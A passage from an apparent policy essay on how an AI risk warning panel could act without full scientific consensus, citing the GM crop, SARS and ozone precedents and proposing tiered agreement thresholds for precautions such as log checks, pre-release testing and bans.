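The main objection to all these designs is that governments may ignore a warning that lacks wide agreement. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, write that people accept evidence more readily when they think scientists agree about it. Their example is genetically modified crops. After studies over several decades converged on the view that approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones, much of the debate moved from safety to ethics and economics. Oweke makes the objection in political terms, writing that scientific bodies "lose authority and wither" when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy.

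The objection is strongest when the action is likely to meet resistance. A government that wants to ban a product will face lawsuits and angry companies, and if the panel is divided, opponents of the ban can quote its disagreements. But the crops example also shows how long agreement can take. Velasco and colleagues themselves think AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels provide, and note that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged people from speaking openly about risks.

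Experience of SARS probably mattered more to the response to COVID-19 than the number of experts who had signed a warning, as did the availability of substitutes for CFCs in the response to the ozone hole. These cases don't show that agreement is either necessary or sufficient for action.

A panel can reduce the delay by requiring less agreement for smaller requests. Ten worried members could ask developers to search their logs and check their network connections, which takes so little effort that a 1% chance of danger would justify it. A majority could ask for independent tests before a release. The full panel could take longer to agree on a finding that might support a ban, with the smaller precautions already in place.
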